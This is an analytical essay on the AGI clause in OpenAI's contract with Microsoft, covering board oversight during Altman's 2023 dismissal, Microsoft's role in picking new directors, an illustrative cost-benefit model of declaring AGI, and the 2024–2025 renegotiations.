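OpenAI's board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two independent directors, testified that they had no advance notice and saw screenshots on social media. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Toner was not surprised because she was "used to the board not being very informed", GeekWire reports.

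Altman said in his defence that ChatGPT was a "research preview" built on existing technology. He said the board had discussed a chat product for months, although he probably had not emailed the directors about this release. The defence has some force, because directors could have known how capable OpenAI's models were without knowing when one would be released. But to declare AGI, they would have needed information that is harder to get than a launch date, such as the results of internal tests on an unreleased model and an honest explanation of what those results meant.

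Three directors had that kind of access because they helped run the company. In November 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever made up half of the six-member board, so the independent majority that Altman had described to the Senate in June no longer existed. OpenAI's 2019 rules barred directors with a financial stake from voting where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, which obviously included a declaration of AGI. If any of the three held equity, the rule kept some of the best-informed directors out of that vote and left more of the decision to people who depended on them for information.

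The independent directors had also stopped trusting some of that information. Former board members testified that they removed Altman over his "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Sutskever had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" in a report he prepared for other directors, according to Piedmont Exedra.

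Microsoft may have known more than the independent directors did. According to the CMA, OpenAI had a contractual duty to disclose certain information to Microsoft, and senior decision-makers at the two companies met regularly. Microsoft could also place its own employees inside OpenAI. The nonprofit seems to have had few people of its own. Nadella acknowledged under cross-examination that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, or of any grants or research it had produced, GeekWire reports. He may have been unaware of some, and OpenAI said in 2019 that the nonprofit ran educational programmes and policy initiatives, but neither would have helped a director test whether a model was AGI.

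### November 2023

On November 17, 2023, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and a fourth director, Adam D'Angelo, voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive and remove Brockman from the board. They did not consult Microsoft. Mira Murati, whom they had chosen as interim chief executive, called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news.

Up to this point, the board had behaved as OpenAI's argument required. Four directors had acted against a powerful chief executive without consulting an investor that had put in $13 billion. At least part of their reason concerned the mission, since Sutskever's report also accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence".

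By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to file them on Monday morning. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company could fund the subsidiary and support Altman "in whatever way is needed". Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, including matching their unvested equity, the shares they would receive only if they stayed at OpenAI. That was almost twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

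On Sunday evening Microsoft announced that Altman would lead a new AI lab there. On Monday a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned, according to the CMA. On Tuesday morning Scott confirmed publicly that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to come. That night OpenAI announced Altman's return. Toner and McCauley would leave the board, and D'Angelo would stay. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, would join him.

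Microsoft did all this without using any power over the board. According to Semafor, it blocked the dismissal by threatening to hire Altman and his colleagues. The AGI clause didn't protect the directors against that threat, because it limited Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology, not its hiring of OpenAI's employees, who could take much of their knowledge with them. Sutskever voted to bring Altman back, which he called "a Hail Mary" in his testimony, because he was afraid that the instability would destroy OpenAI.

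Microsoft's part in causing the reversal is less certain. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign, so the revolt did not begin with Microsoft's public offer. Nadella testified that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing" and that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to go to competitors. Even if Nadella preferred not to hire them, Microsoft's offer made the threat to resign much easier to carry out, because hundreds of people could leave together for a company with the money to replace their equity and the computers to continue their work.

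Dismissing Altman was also different from declaring AGI, because both Microsoft and his supporters on the staff opposed the dismissal. If Altman had favoured a declaration, the staff might have backed it and Microsoft might have been the only opponent. The November events are therefore poor evidence about a declaration that OpenAI's management wanted, but better evidence about one it opposed. The directors would then have had to hold out against the same people who had defeated them in five days, with the same threat available.

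### Microsoft's part in choosing the new board

While Altman was negotiating his return, he exchanged text messages with Nadella, Scott and Smith about who might join the board. The names became public during Nadella's testimony in May 2026. Scott gave Diane Greene, a former chief executive of Google Cloud, a "strong, strong no". Nadella also objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. He testified that both had ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, and Smith and Scott put forward many others, according to GeekWire.

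Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Smith considered Summers "so mercurial" that appointing him was too risky. Altman said he would accept Summers and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers's phone number, and Summers joined the board that month. Desmond-Hellmann joined later, but Greene and Gordon did not join.

Musk's lawyers presented the messages as evidence that Microsoft influenced a board on which it had no formal role. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Both points are consistent with the messages. Altman was not a director at the time, and Microsoft had no right to approve appointments. But Altman was negotiating the terms of his return with the remaining directors, and he wanted to know which candidates OpenAI's largest investor would accept.

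OpenAI had told the Senate that its directors served humanity, but nobody in the text thread was choosing directors for that purpose. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his suggestions had a background in safety, Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem, and that the board needed "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". Microsoft's part looks less unusual when compared with arbitration, because companies in a dispute often have a say in who arbitrates it, and the new directors might one day have had to decide whether Microsoft's rights had ended. But OpenAI had not described its board as a neutral referee between two companies.

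In December 2023 Microsoft also gained the right to appoint a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board. Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024) reports that Microsoft had pushed for the position after Altman's dismissal and gave it up in July 2024, citing "significant progress". An observer could have warned Microsoft that a declaration of AGI was coming, but could not have voted against it.

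Microsoft told the CMA that OpenAI could and did act independently, citing OpenAI's partnership with Apple as an example. That partnership is reasonable evidence that OpenAI's management could choose its own partners. It is weaker evidence that the nonprofit's directors could have made a decision that both management and Microsoft opposed.

### What a declaration would have left Microsoft with

By 2023 Microsoft had built products around OpenAI's models, so losing access to AGI, and probably to every later model, would have mattered greatly to the company. The CMA's decision confirms that OpenAI kept exclusive rights to certain AGI-related intellectual property under the 2023 agreement.

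Declaring that OpenAI had built AGI would have ended Microsoft's right to use the system, but OpenAI would still have needed Microsoft's computers to run it. Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI had to run all its models and services on Azure, so if it had built AGI in 2023 or 2024, it would most likely have done so in Microsoft's data centres. Altman also told the Senate that OpenAI did not share the weights of its most powerful models with anyone except Microsoft. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

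This put Microsoft in a strong position to negotiate new terms, even if the directors won every argument about the contract. That position weakened in January 2025, when Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could build additional capacity with other suppliers, mainly for research and training. OpenAI still had to run its API on Microsoft's cloud.

### Would ending Microsoft's rights have helped?

In its 2019 announcement of the deal, OpenAI said its mission required it to build AGI and also to ensure that AGI was "deployed safely and securely", that society was well prepared, and that people shared widely in the economic gains.

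The clause could have contributed to the first of these. Suppose OpenAI had built AGI and its directors thought releasing it would be dangerous. If Microsoft's licence had covered the system, Microsoft might have been entitled to put it into Copilot anyway. With AGI excluded, the directors could have kept it out of Microsoft's products without breaking a contract. They would also have had more time to prepare, because they would not have owed a commercial partner a working product.

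However, the clause did not require the directors to use that time. They could have declared AGI and released it through ChatGPT the next day, or licensed it to Amazon, or back to Microsoft at a higher price. The exclusion applied only to Microsoft, so OpenAI's own conduct after AGI depended on the Charter and on who sat on the board. By contrast, the directors of the new company created in the October 2025 restructuring may consider only the mission when making safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

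The clause also had no safety standard for systems that fell short of AGI, which the companies had defined by how much work a system could do. A model could be very good at breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a weapon and still be unable to do most paid jobs. Microsoft's licence would have covered that model like any other product.

The clause also did not slow OpenAI down. The arrangement depended on selling earlier models to pay for AGI, so better sales let OpenAI move faster. In 2024 Altman told Stanford students that he did not care whether OpenAI burned $500 million or $50 billion a year, as long as it could pay its bills. "We're making AGI," he said (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI had formed a Superalignment team to find ways of keeping extremely powerful AI under control, but it disbanded the team shortly after Sutskever left in May 2024. The AGI clause, then in force,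 had no bearing on that decision.

A declaration of AGI would have reduced the number of companies with access to it from two to one. That could have concentrated power further, which OpenAI had promised to avoid in its Charter. The public would have benefited only if the nonprofit had then shared the technology or the money, and under the capped-profit structure the money depended on a separate safeguard.

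### The cap on profits

The cap needed no declaration to take effect, because OpenAI could measure its payouts in dollars. Under the AGI clause, OpenAI's board would have had to judge whether a system outperformed people.

The cap was weak because it was so high. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites Matt Levine's estimate that investors could receive a total of about $272 billion. Under that estimate, the nonprofit would have received nothing if OpenAI had paid out $250 billion over its lifetime, and $728 billion, or about 73 percent, if it had paid out $1 trillion.

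Mowshowitz also quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who used the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of the value of AGI to put OpenAI's worth at $30.9 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out that much, more than 99 percent would go to the nonprofit. These figures are speculative, but at that scale the cap would have constrained investors far more than Amy Hood expected in 2019.

The cap also did not apply to Microsoft's sales of cloud services to OpenAI, which Hood expected to bring its largest gains, or to Microsoft's own products. If Microsoft had been allowed to put AGI into Copilot, it could have earned trillions of dollars from customers without reaching the limit on its investment return. The AGI clause prevented this by denying Microsoft the technology. Without the cap, however, a shareholder with no right to use AGI could still have collected an unlimited share of the profits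 from it.

The two safeguards therefore worked best together, and both assumed that AGI would be extraordinarily valuable to whoever controlled it. In a May 2025 letter quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure, which he wanted to replace, had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". The same reasoning weakens the case for the clause. If several companies have AGI, Microsoft can buy it from another developer, so it loses much less when OpenAI's board declares AGI.

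Levine's hypothetical about the board paying off its investors shows how the cap and the nonprofit's control were supposed to work if everything went well. In his story, the investors have "no legal recourse", and the board returns to running OpenAI for humanity's benefit. The superintelligence solves everyone's problems, and nobody needs Microsoft's products any more. Willison (2023) posted the passage on November 20, the day OpenAI's staff threatened to resign.

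Levine was joking, but the legal position he described was close to what OpenAI had told the Senate. His story, however, starts after the difficult part, when OpenAI already has a superintelligence that is "benign" and "carefully governed", and there is enough money to pay everyone. The directors who dismissed Altman that month still needed Microsoft's computers, and most of their employees were ready to leave.

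## What did the clause give each company reason to do?

The clause gave each company reasons to act long before anyone had built AGI. A declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board could have been worth billions of dollars to OpenAI, and most of that money would have come from Microsoft. The board never made a declaration while the clause was in force, but both companies had to plan for the chance that it would.

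The clause gave OpenAI an option in the financial sense, which is a right to do something with no duty to do it. Someone with an option to buy a house at a fixed price will use it if the house turns out to be worth more, and can otherwise let it lapse. Similarly, OpenAI could end or narrow Microsoft's rights by finding that it had built AGI, or it could leave the deal as it was. Unlike the holder of an option on a house, who cannot use it to dispute what the house is worth, OpenAI also judged whether it had met the condition for using its option.

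### Incomplete contracts and hold-up

Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not settle what happens in every situation that matters. The parties may fail to foresee an event, or they may foresee it but be unable to describe it well enough for a court to recognise it. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, a 1988 paper by Oliver Hart and John Moore, deals with things that both parties can observe but cannot prove to an outsider. For example, a restaurant owner and a chef may both know that the food has got worse, but a contract that cuts the chef's pay when the food is bad is hard to enforce, because a court cannot check how last month's dinners tasted. The parties end up renegotiating, and the result depends on who would lose less by walking away.

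The two companies might not have agreed, even in private, on whether OpenAI had built AGI.

An incomplete contract is most dangerous to a party that has already spent money it cannot get back. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978), by Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian, explains why with the example of a publisher that agrees to pay $5,500 a day to use a printing press when the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the owner has installed the press, the publisher can demand a discount of almost $2,000 a day, because the owner would still earn more by accepting than by switching customers. Economists call this hold-up. An owner who expects it may refuse to install the press, or the publisher may have to buy it.

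Like the press owner, Microsoft had made investments it couldn't easily reverse. It had built supercomputers for OpenAI and products around OpenAI's models, and Nadella called the decision to invest a "one-way door", according to GeekWire. Once Microsoft had invested, OpenAI could use the clause as implicit leverage when asking for better terms. But OpenAI had its own sunk commitments. It ran its models on Azure and needed Microsoft's approval to change its corporate structure, so Microsoft could hold up OpenAI too.

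Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that what matters is who has the right to decide questions a contract leaves open. Giving one party that right encourages it to invest, because it can expect to keep more of the gains, and discourages the other party, which can expect to keep less. Applied to the AGI clause, the argument predicts that Microsoft would try to depend less on OpenAI.

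Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton's *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992) studied a case closer to OpenAI's, in which an entrepreneur cares about something besides money and an investor cares only about money. Sometimes the best contract for them transfers control from one to the other when a particular signal appears, such as poor early results. The AGI clause similarly gave OpenAI full control of its technology once AGI arrived. But Aghion and Bolton's model assumes that a court can verify the signal, and courts had no established way to check whether AGI had arrived.

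### When would a declaration have paid?

A simple calculation shows how much depended on the person or body making the decision. Let *p* be the chance that a declaration would stand, *G* what OpenAI would gain if it did, and *C* what making the declaration would cost. OpenAI would come out ahead by declaring AGI when

*p* × *G* > *C*.

The harm is not multiplied by *p* because OpenAI would have suffered most of it even if the declaration failed. Microsoft would have gone to court and lost trust in OpenAI either way.

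One reason for OpenAI to declare AGI was that it might no longer have to pay Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue. Garfinkle (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* that OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion in 2025. Twenty percent of that is $2.6 billion. If the terms in force before October 2025 had continued, and the board had declared AGI at the start of 2026 and thereby ended the revenue share, OpenAI would have saved about $13 billion by the end of 2030, assuming flat revenue.

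The other numbers are illustrative. OpenAI would also have been free to sell through other clouds. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft wants to cut OpenAI’s “AGI escape hatch”*, API sales made up about a quarter of OpenAI's annualized revenue of $12 billion in 2025. That is roughly $3 billion a year. If selling on Amazon's and Google's clouds had doubled those sales, and OpenAI had kept a little under half of the extra revenue after costs, it would have gained another $7 billion over five years, bringing *G* to $20 billion.

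The best starting point for estimating the cost, *C*, is how much OpenAI bought from Microsoft. According to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, leaked accounts show $17.2 billion in expenses to Microsoft in 2025. If a hostile Microsoft had made OpenAI pay 10 percent more for the same services, the extra cost over five years would have been about $9 billion. Adding $1 billion for litigation and $2 billion for damaged trust and more expensive capital brings *C* to $12 billion.

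With these figures, OpenAI would have needed at least a 60 percent chance of success. The table compares three ways of deciding, each with weak and strong evidence that the system was AGI. The probabilities are also illustrative.

| Who decides | Weak evidence: *p* and *p* × *G* | Strong evidence: *p* and *p* × *G* | Does OpenAI declare when *C* is $12 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board alone | 65%, $13 billion | 90%, $18 billion | Yes, in both cases |
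| The board, if Microsoft agrees | 5%, $1 billion | 5%, $1 billion | No, in both cases |
| An independent panel | 20%, $4 billion | 90%, $18 billion | Only with strong evidence |

Dhanam's *Microsoft–OpenAI tension builds over future of AGI access* describes OpenAI's board as having the power to declare AGI "in good faith". When the board alone made that decision, even a declaration based on weak evidence could have stood, because Microsoft would have struggled to prove bad faith.

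If Microsoft has to agree, the strength of the evidence hardly matters. Every dollar OpenAI saved on the revenue share would be a dollar Microsoft lost, so Microsoft would want at least that much in return. The two companies could only bargain over the $7 billion from selling elsewhere, and some of that would come out of Microsoft's own sales. Under the 2023 agreement, Microsoft had to approve the method for deciding whether OpenAI's systems could earn enough to count as sufficient AGI, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. Microsoft could therefore have delayed or blocked a finding under the profit test, even without any say over the original definition.

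Only the panel makes the decision depend on what OpenAI has built, provided that its members are competent and independent. A panel could also lower *C*, the cost of a declaration, because Microsoft and other investors would find it harder to accuse OpenAI of acting in bad faith. But if *C* fell to $3 billion, a 20 percent chance of gaining $20 billion would be worth taking, and OpenAI would have reason to send the panel weak cases in the hope that it would approve one.

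### How the answer changes with revenue and time

The 60 percent threshold depends heavily on what OpenAI expected to pay Microsoft. Microsoft offset part of OpenAI's revenue share by paying OpenAI roughly 20 percent of revenue from Bing and its Azure OpenAI service. The Decoder, citing documents that Zitron obtained, reports that Microsoft's net receipts were $493.8 million in 2024 and $865.9 million in the first three quarters of 2025. At that 2025 rate, OpenAI would have paid a net $5.8 billion over five years. That figure applies if a declaration would have ended the payments in both directions. If Microsoft had kept selling older models and paying OpenAI for them, OpenAI's saving would have been closer to the full 20 percent share it paid Microsoft.

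Growth has a much larger effect. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* reports an estimate that the $38 billion cap agreed in April 2026 would save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. Without the cap, OpenAI would have paid about $135 billion, which implies total revenue of $675 billion at a 20 percent share. According to China Daily (2026), Reuters could not immediately verify the report of a $38 billion cap, and the revenue forecast behind the estimate is very optimistic. But OpenAI's managers would have made their decision using forecasts like this one. The next table keeps the other illustrative figures the same.

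| Revenue share saved through 2030 | *G* | Lowest *p* at which declaring pays |
|---|---|---|
| Net payments at the 2025 rate: $5.8 billion | $12.8 billion | 94% |
| 20 percent of flat revenue: $13 billion | $20 billion | 60% |
| 20 percent of forecast revenue: $135 billion | $142 billion | 8% |

The more successful OpenAI expected its business to be, the more it stood to gain from declaring AGI. Under the revenue forecast, it would have had reason to do so even if it expected to lose. The cost would also have grown, since a company with that much revenue needs far more computing, but it would have had to rise more than tenfold to keep the threshold at 94 percent.

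OpenAI also had to decide when to declare, because waiting could be worth more than declaring immediately, even when declaring immediately would make money. With weak evidence and flat revenue, declaring at the start of 2026 would have been worth $13 billion minus $12 billion, or $1 billion. Waiting a year would have cut the gain by one-fifth, to $16 billion. But if there was an even chance that better models would raise *p* to 90 percent by then, waiting would have been worth $1.2 billion on average, because OpenAI could choose not to declare if the evidence stayed weak.

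That advantage would have disappeared by January 2028, when only three years of the agreement would have remained and *G* would have been $12 billion, no more than the cost. OpenAI would then have had no financial reason to declare AGI, even if the evidence was clear.

### What pulled OpenAI in each direction

OpenAI wanted most of what declaring AGI offered. In 2025 it was already seeking to share less of its revenue. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft to hold a third of OpenAI*, OpenAI told some investors that the rate would fall to around 8 percent by 2030, letting it keep more than $50 billion in revenue. OpenAI also wanted to sell its models through Google and Amazon.

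The clause also gave OpenAI a reason to tell Microsoft less. If Microsoft understood how OpenAI built its models, losing access to the next one would hurt it less, so the threat of declaring AGI would be weaker. The Decoder reports that Mustafa Suleyman, whom Microsoft had hired to lead its AI work, complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its contractual obligations. Because OpenAI shared information selectively, Microsoft's teams had trouble understanding techniques such as chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out the steps of a problem before answering. OpenAI had another motive for secrecy, since the companies had been competing for the same business customers since March 2023, and these accounts don't show how much each motive contributed.

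But OpenAI also had strong reason to keep Microsoft's goodwill. Its $17.2 billion in expenses to Microsoft was more than its revenue in 2025 and about half of its costs. Quartz (2026) reports that Michael Wetter, the Microsoft deals executive, put Microsoft's total revenue from the relationship at roughly $9.5 billion in recorded testimony, which is hard to reconcile with the $17.2 billion. Wetter may have been describing an earlier period or counting differently. Even $9.5 billion is a large sum for a company that lost money every year.

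By 2025, OpenAI also depended on Microsoft to secure funding from others. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* (Field, 2025) explains that OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not complete its restructuring by the end of the year, and Microsoft had to approve it. If Microsoft had responded to a declaration by withholding approval, the illustrative cost would have risen from $12 billion to $22 billion. That is more than the $20 billion gain, so a declaration would have lost OpenAI money even if it was certain to stand.

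These calculations assume that OpenAI wanted to maximise its own income, which was not its nonprofit board's purpose. A director who cared only about the mission would have ignored the revenue share but would still have considered the threat to OpenAI's supply of computing.

### What Microsoft had reason to do

Microsoft sold OpenAI's models, so it wanted them to improve, but it did not want anyone to recognise them as AGI. It therefore had reason to argue for a very high standard. According to The Decoder, Nadella dismissed talk of AGI as "hype" and benchmark-hacking, and proposed that the real test was the world economy growing by 10 percent a year. That test is far more demanding than the contract's definition. A system could outperform people at most paid work and still fail Nadella's test for years if companies were slow to adopt it or regulators kept it out of some jobs. In the 2025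 negotiations the companies also discussed replacing AGI with a higher threshold, artificial superintelligence.

A higher standard for declaring AGI would only postpone Microsoft's loss of rights, so the company also had reason to seek rights that would survive a declaration. It asked OpenAI to drop the clause and to extend Microsoft's access beyond 2030, and it got much of this in the October 2025 agreement.

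Microsoft could protect itself without OpenAI's consent by having other models ready. It developed a cheaper family of models, Phi, after OpenAI failed to deliver Arrakis, a more efficient model meant to cut Microsoft's costs. Suleyman indicated that Microsoft's own models would stay three to six months behind OpenAI's, and the company tested other developers' models in Copilot, according to Windows Central. In September 2025 it began buying AI from Anthropic. A model six months behind the best would have been enough to keep Copilot useful if OpenAI had cut off its newest systems.

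Microsoft could take this only so far because the contract barred it from developing AGI. The bar ran until 2030, The Decoder reports, citing the Wall Street Journal.

Microsoft would probably have built its own models even without the clause, because they were cheaper to run and the two companies competed for customers. By June 2026, after the clause appears to have ended, Microsoft had its own frontier models, as Sweezy (2026) reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. But its precautions had not gone very far, since around 70 percent of its AI revenue still depended on OpenAI, according to an analysis of company filings reported by Corden (2026) in *“Around 70%” of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*.

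Microsoft's behavior only partly supports Grossman and Hart's argument. Microsoft looked for alternatives, but it also invested $10 billion in 2023 while the clause was in force. It may have thought a declaration of AGI was very unlikely, or that it could renegotiate before one came.

### Did the clause distort what the companies said about AGI?

Most developers benefit from saying that AGI is close, because it attracts investors and staff. The clause gave OpenAI another reason to say so, since every such statement made a declaration of AGI more believable to Microsoft. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI". Sources later told the Wall Street Journal that Altman thought OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI, according to Futurism. The October 2025 agreement made a declaration far less useful against Microsoft. On the day OpenAI announced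 it, Altman called the term AGI "hugely overloaded" and said it was more useful to aim for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Field.

The timing fits the idea that the clause affected Altman's statements, but it is weak evidence. Many researchers had grown tired of the term "AGI", and Altman could have changed emphasis for that reason alone. At the launch of GPT-5, while the companies were still negotiating, he also acknowledged that the model lacked several important things, according to Windows Central. He would have had little reason to say so if he had been determined to make a declaration of AGI look imminent.

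Nadella's scepticism deserves the same caution, because Microsoft saved money as long as nobody thought OpenAI had built AGI. Both executives may have believed what they said. But regulators and other outsiders who wanted to know how capable these systems were heard opposite answers from the two companies with the best information, and each company's answer matched its financial interest.

The clause also created a less visible risk inside OpenAI, that the company's interests would influence how it judged its own systems. To support a declaration, OpenAI would have had to choose which tasks to test and how much human help to allow. Windows Central mentions a report that OpenAI might declare AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Such an agent would not meet the contract's definition by itself, but a company with $20 billion at stake could be tempted to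 treat it as a sign that the other required capabilities would soon follow. If OpenAI needed Microsoft's help that year, it could instead be tempted not to announce a stronger result.

### A threat that did not need to be carried out

OpenAI could benefit from its right to declare AGI without using it, because Microsoft had reason to pay OpenAI to give that right up. If Microsoft thought there was a 10 percent chance of a declaration that would cost it $20 billion, it should have been willing to give up as much as $2 billion to remove the risk. Both companies could gain from such a deal, because they would avoid a lawsuit over a declaration and the damage to their business.

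OpenAI's threat to invoke the clause gave it leverage only if Microsoft believed it, and by late 2025 OpenAI had a great deal to lose by following through. According to Windows Central, a source told the Financial Times of the clause, "It’s a threat, but it’s more like mutually assured destruction". The source argued that OpenAI would not be able to raise money again if it failed to restructure by the end of the year. Microsoft still could not know exactly how OpenAI's directors weighed the risks, and even a small chance of a very large loss gave it reason to negotiate over the clause.

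Using the clause as a bargaining chip conflicted with its purpose, because it protected the mission only while OpenAI kept it. OpenAI could give it up in exchange for a lower revenue share or permission to restructure, and the public, whom the clause was supposed to benefit, had no say in the terms.

### The case that a bad-faith declaration was never likely

The calculation may make OpenAI look more opportunistic than it was. Oliver Williamson argued in *Credible Commitments* (1983) that companies can make a deal safer by making themselves vulnerable to each other, much as rulers once exchanged hostages to secure a treaty. OpenAI and Microsoft had done something similar, since each could seriously harm the other but would also suffer for it.

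OpenAI also had reason not to declare AGI on doubtful grounds because it expected to raise money for years and needed to protect its reputation with investors. An investor who had watched Microsoft lose its rights that way would have demanded tougher terms or stayed away. OpenAI had told prospective investors that its reliance on Microsoft was a key risk, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI flags reliance on Microsoft and compute as key risks*.

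The companies' behaviour supports this view. OpenAI did not declare AGI in almost seven years, although it released several models that enthusiasts might have called AGI. Microsoft showed similar restraint in February 2026, when OpenAI made Amazon the exclusive outside cloud provider for Frontier, its platform for managing AI agents. Microsoft "made some noises about disputing" the deal but did not take legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

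Concern for its reputation restrains a company less when outsiders cannot tell whether it has behaved badly. If OpenAI had declared AGI based on an impressive model, some investors would have seen a broken promise and others a historic achievement. The two companies also depended on each other less as OpenAI rented computing from CoreWeave, Google and Oracle, which made a break with Microsoft less damaging.

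OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computers made a false declaration of AGI unlikely, but it also made a justified one less likely. Strong evidence would have improved OpenAI's chance of winning in court, but it would not have given the company another supplier.

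## How was the clause used in the bargaining of 2024 and 2025?

OpenAI and Microsoft spent most of 2025 renegotiating their agreement, including the AGI clause. OpenAI's board did not declare AGI during the talks. The first reports of the bargaining to mention the clause described it as something OpenAI might give up.

Neither company said much in public about the negotiations. OpenAI published its plan to restructure, its investor SoftBank published the conditions on its funding, and OpenAI and Microsoft issued brief joint statements. Almost everything else comes from press reports based on unnamed sources. Many of those sources were close to one company or the other, so they had reason to make that company's position look strong.

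### OpenAI considers dropping the clause

On December 6, 2024, the Financial Times' *OpenAI seeks to unlock investment by ditching ‘AGI’ clause with Microsoft* described discussions inside OpenAI about removing the clause, which would let Microsoft keep investing and retain access to all of OpenAI's technology after AGI. According to several unnamed people, the board was discussing options and had not made a final decision. OpenAI declined to comment on the specifics, and Microsoft declined to comment.

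The newspaper's explanation for the idea was that OpenAI needed much more money, and Microsoft might be reluctant to provide it if OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access to the resulting technology.

Two days before the report, Altman told a New York Times conference that OpenAI intended to treat AGI as "a mile marker along the way" and had left itself some flexibility. He also said that OpenAI would have chosen a different structure if it had known how much capital it would need. Under the contract then in force, reaching AGI could have ended Microsoft's right to OpenAI's newest technology, a larger change than the phrase "mile marker" suggests.

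On December 27, OpenAI (2024) published its plan to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. It wrote that investors at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The new corporation would run and control the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

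OpenAI complained in the plan that its existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those financing the mission. Eighteen months earlier, Altman had described much the same feature to the Senate as a protection, saying that the principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors.

The published plan does not mention the AGI clause but would have created a problem for it. A nonprofit that ran charitable programmes and no longer controlled the laboratory would have been badly placed to judge whether the laboratory had built AGI. In May 2025 OpenAI said that the nonprofit would instead keep control.

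### What OpenAI stood to lose without Microsoft's consent

Microsoft had the right to approve changes to OpenAI's corporate structure, so OpenAI could not carry out its plan alone. OpenAI also had a deadline. *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), from the Japanese investment group SoftBank, describes a deal worth up to $40 billion. OpenAI would get $10 billion in April 2025 and up to $30 billion more in December, but the second payment would fall to $10 billion unless OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026. A waterfall is the order in which a company pays out its profits, so the condition amounted to replacing the capped-profit system.

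SoftBank planned to pass $10 billion of the $40 billion to other investors and invest $30 billion itself. A missed deadline would have cut SoftBank's own share to $20 billion. That $10 billion reduction is the loss most press reports mention, but OpenAI could have lost as much as $20 billion if the other investors had also stayed away.

Money from earlier investors was also at risk. Criddle, Kinder and colleagues (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *Microsoft prepared to walk away from high-stakes OpenAI talks* that investors in OpenAI's previous two funding rounds had agreed to terms that would turn their equity into debt if the conversion failed. They could also ask for some of their money back if the conversion was delayed or abandoned. People close to OpenAI were confident that investors would stand by their commitments even if the conversion was late.

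SoftBank set no condition about the AGI clause. OpenAI could have met SoftBank's terms without changing the clause, provided that Microsoft agreed to the restructuring. The clause was up for negotiation because Microsoft could ask for concessions in return for its agreement, and because OpenAI wanted other changes to the contract at the same time.

### What each company wanted in 2025

The most obvious dispute was over the size of Microsoft's stake in the new corporation. Criddle and her colleagues reported that proposals over the previous year had ranged from 20 to 49 percent. The companies were also negotiating over Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through Azure and its right of first refusal on computing contracts, which let it take new work before OpenAI could go to another supplier.

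Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause or keep its access after AGI, and was reluctant to make concessions on its share of OpenAI's revenue. By June the Financial Times expected the companies to drop the clause. Siegler's *OpenAI and Microsoft Risk Open War* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hoped to loosen Microsoft's grip on its products and computing and win approval for the conversion. The companies also disagreed about Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was trying to buy. Microsoft had access to all of OpenAI's intellectual property and sold its own coding assistant, and OpenAI did not want it to get Windsurf's technology too.

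That month, unnamed sources described threats by both companies. Microsoft was prepared to abandon the talks and rely on its existing contract, which gave it access to OpenAI's technology until 2030. One person close to Microsoft said it was "happy with the current contract". OpenAI's executives had discussed what they saw as a "nuclear option", according to the Journal report quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI May Raise the Antitrust Weapon Against its Partner Microsoft*. The option was to accuse Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour, ask federal regulators to review the contract and campaign in public. But Criddle and her colleagues reported that the two sides were meeting daily and hoped to reach a deal.

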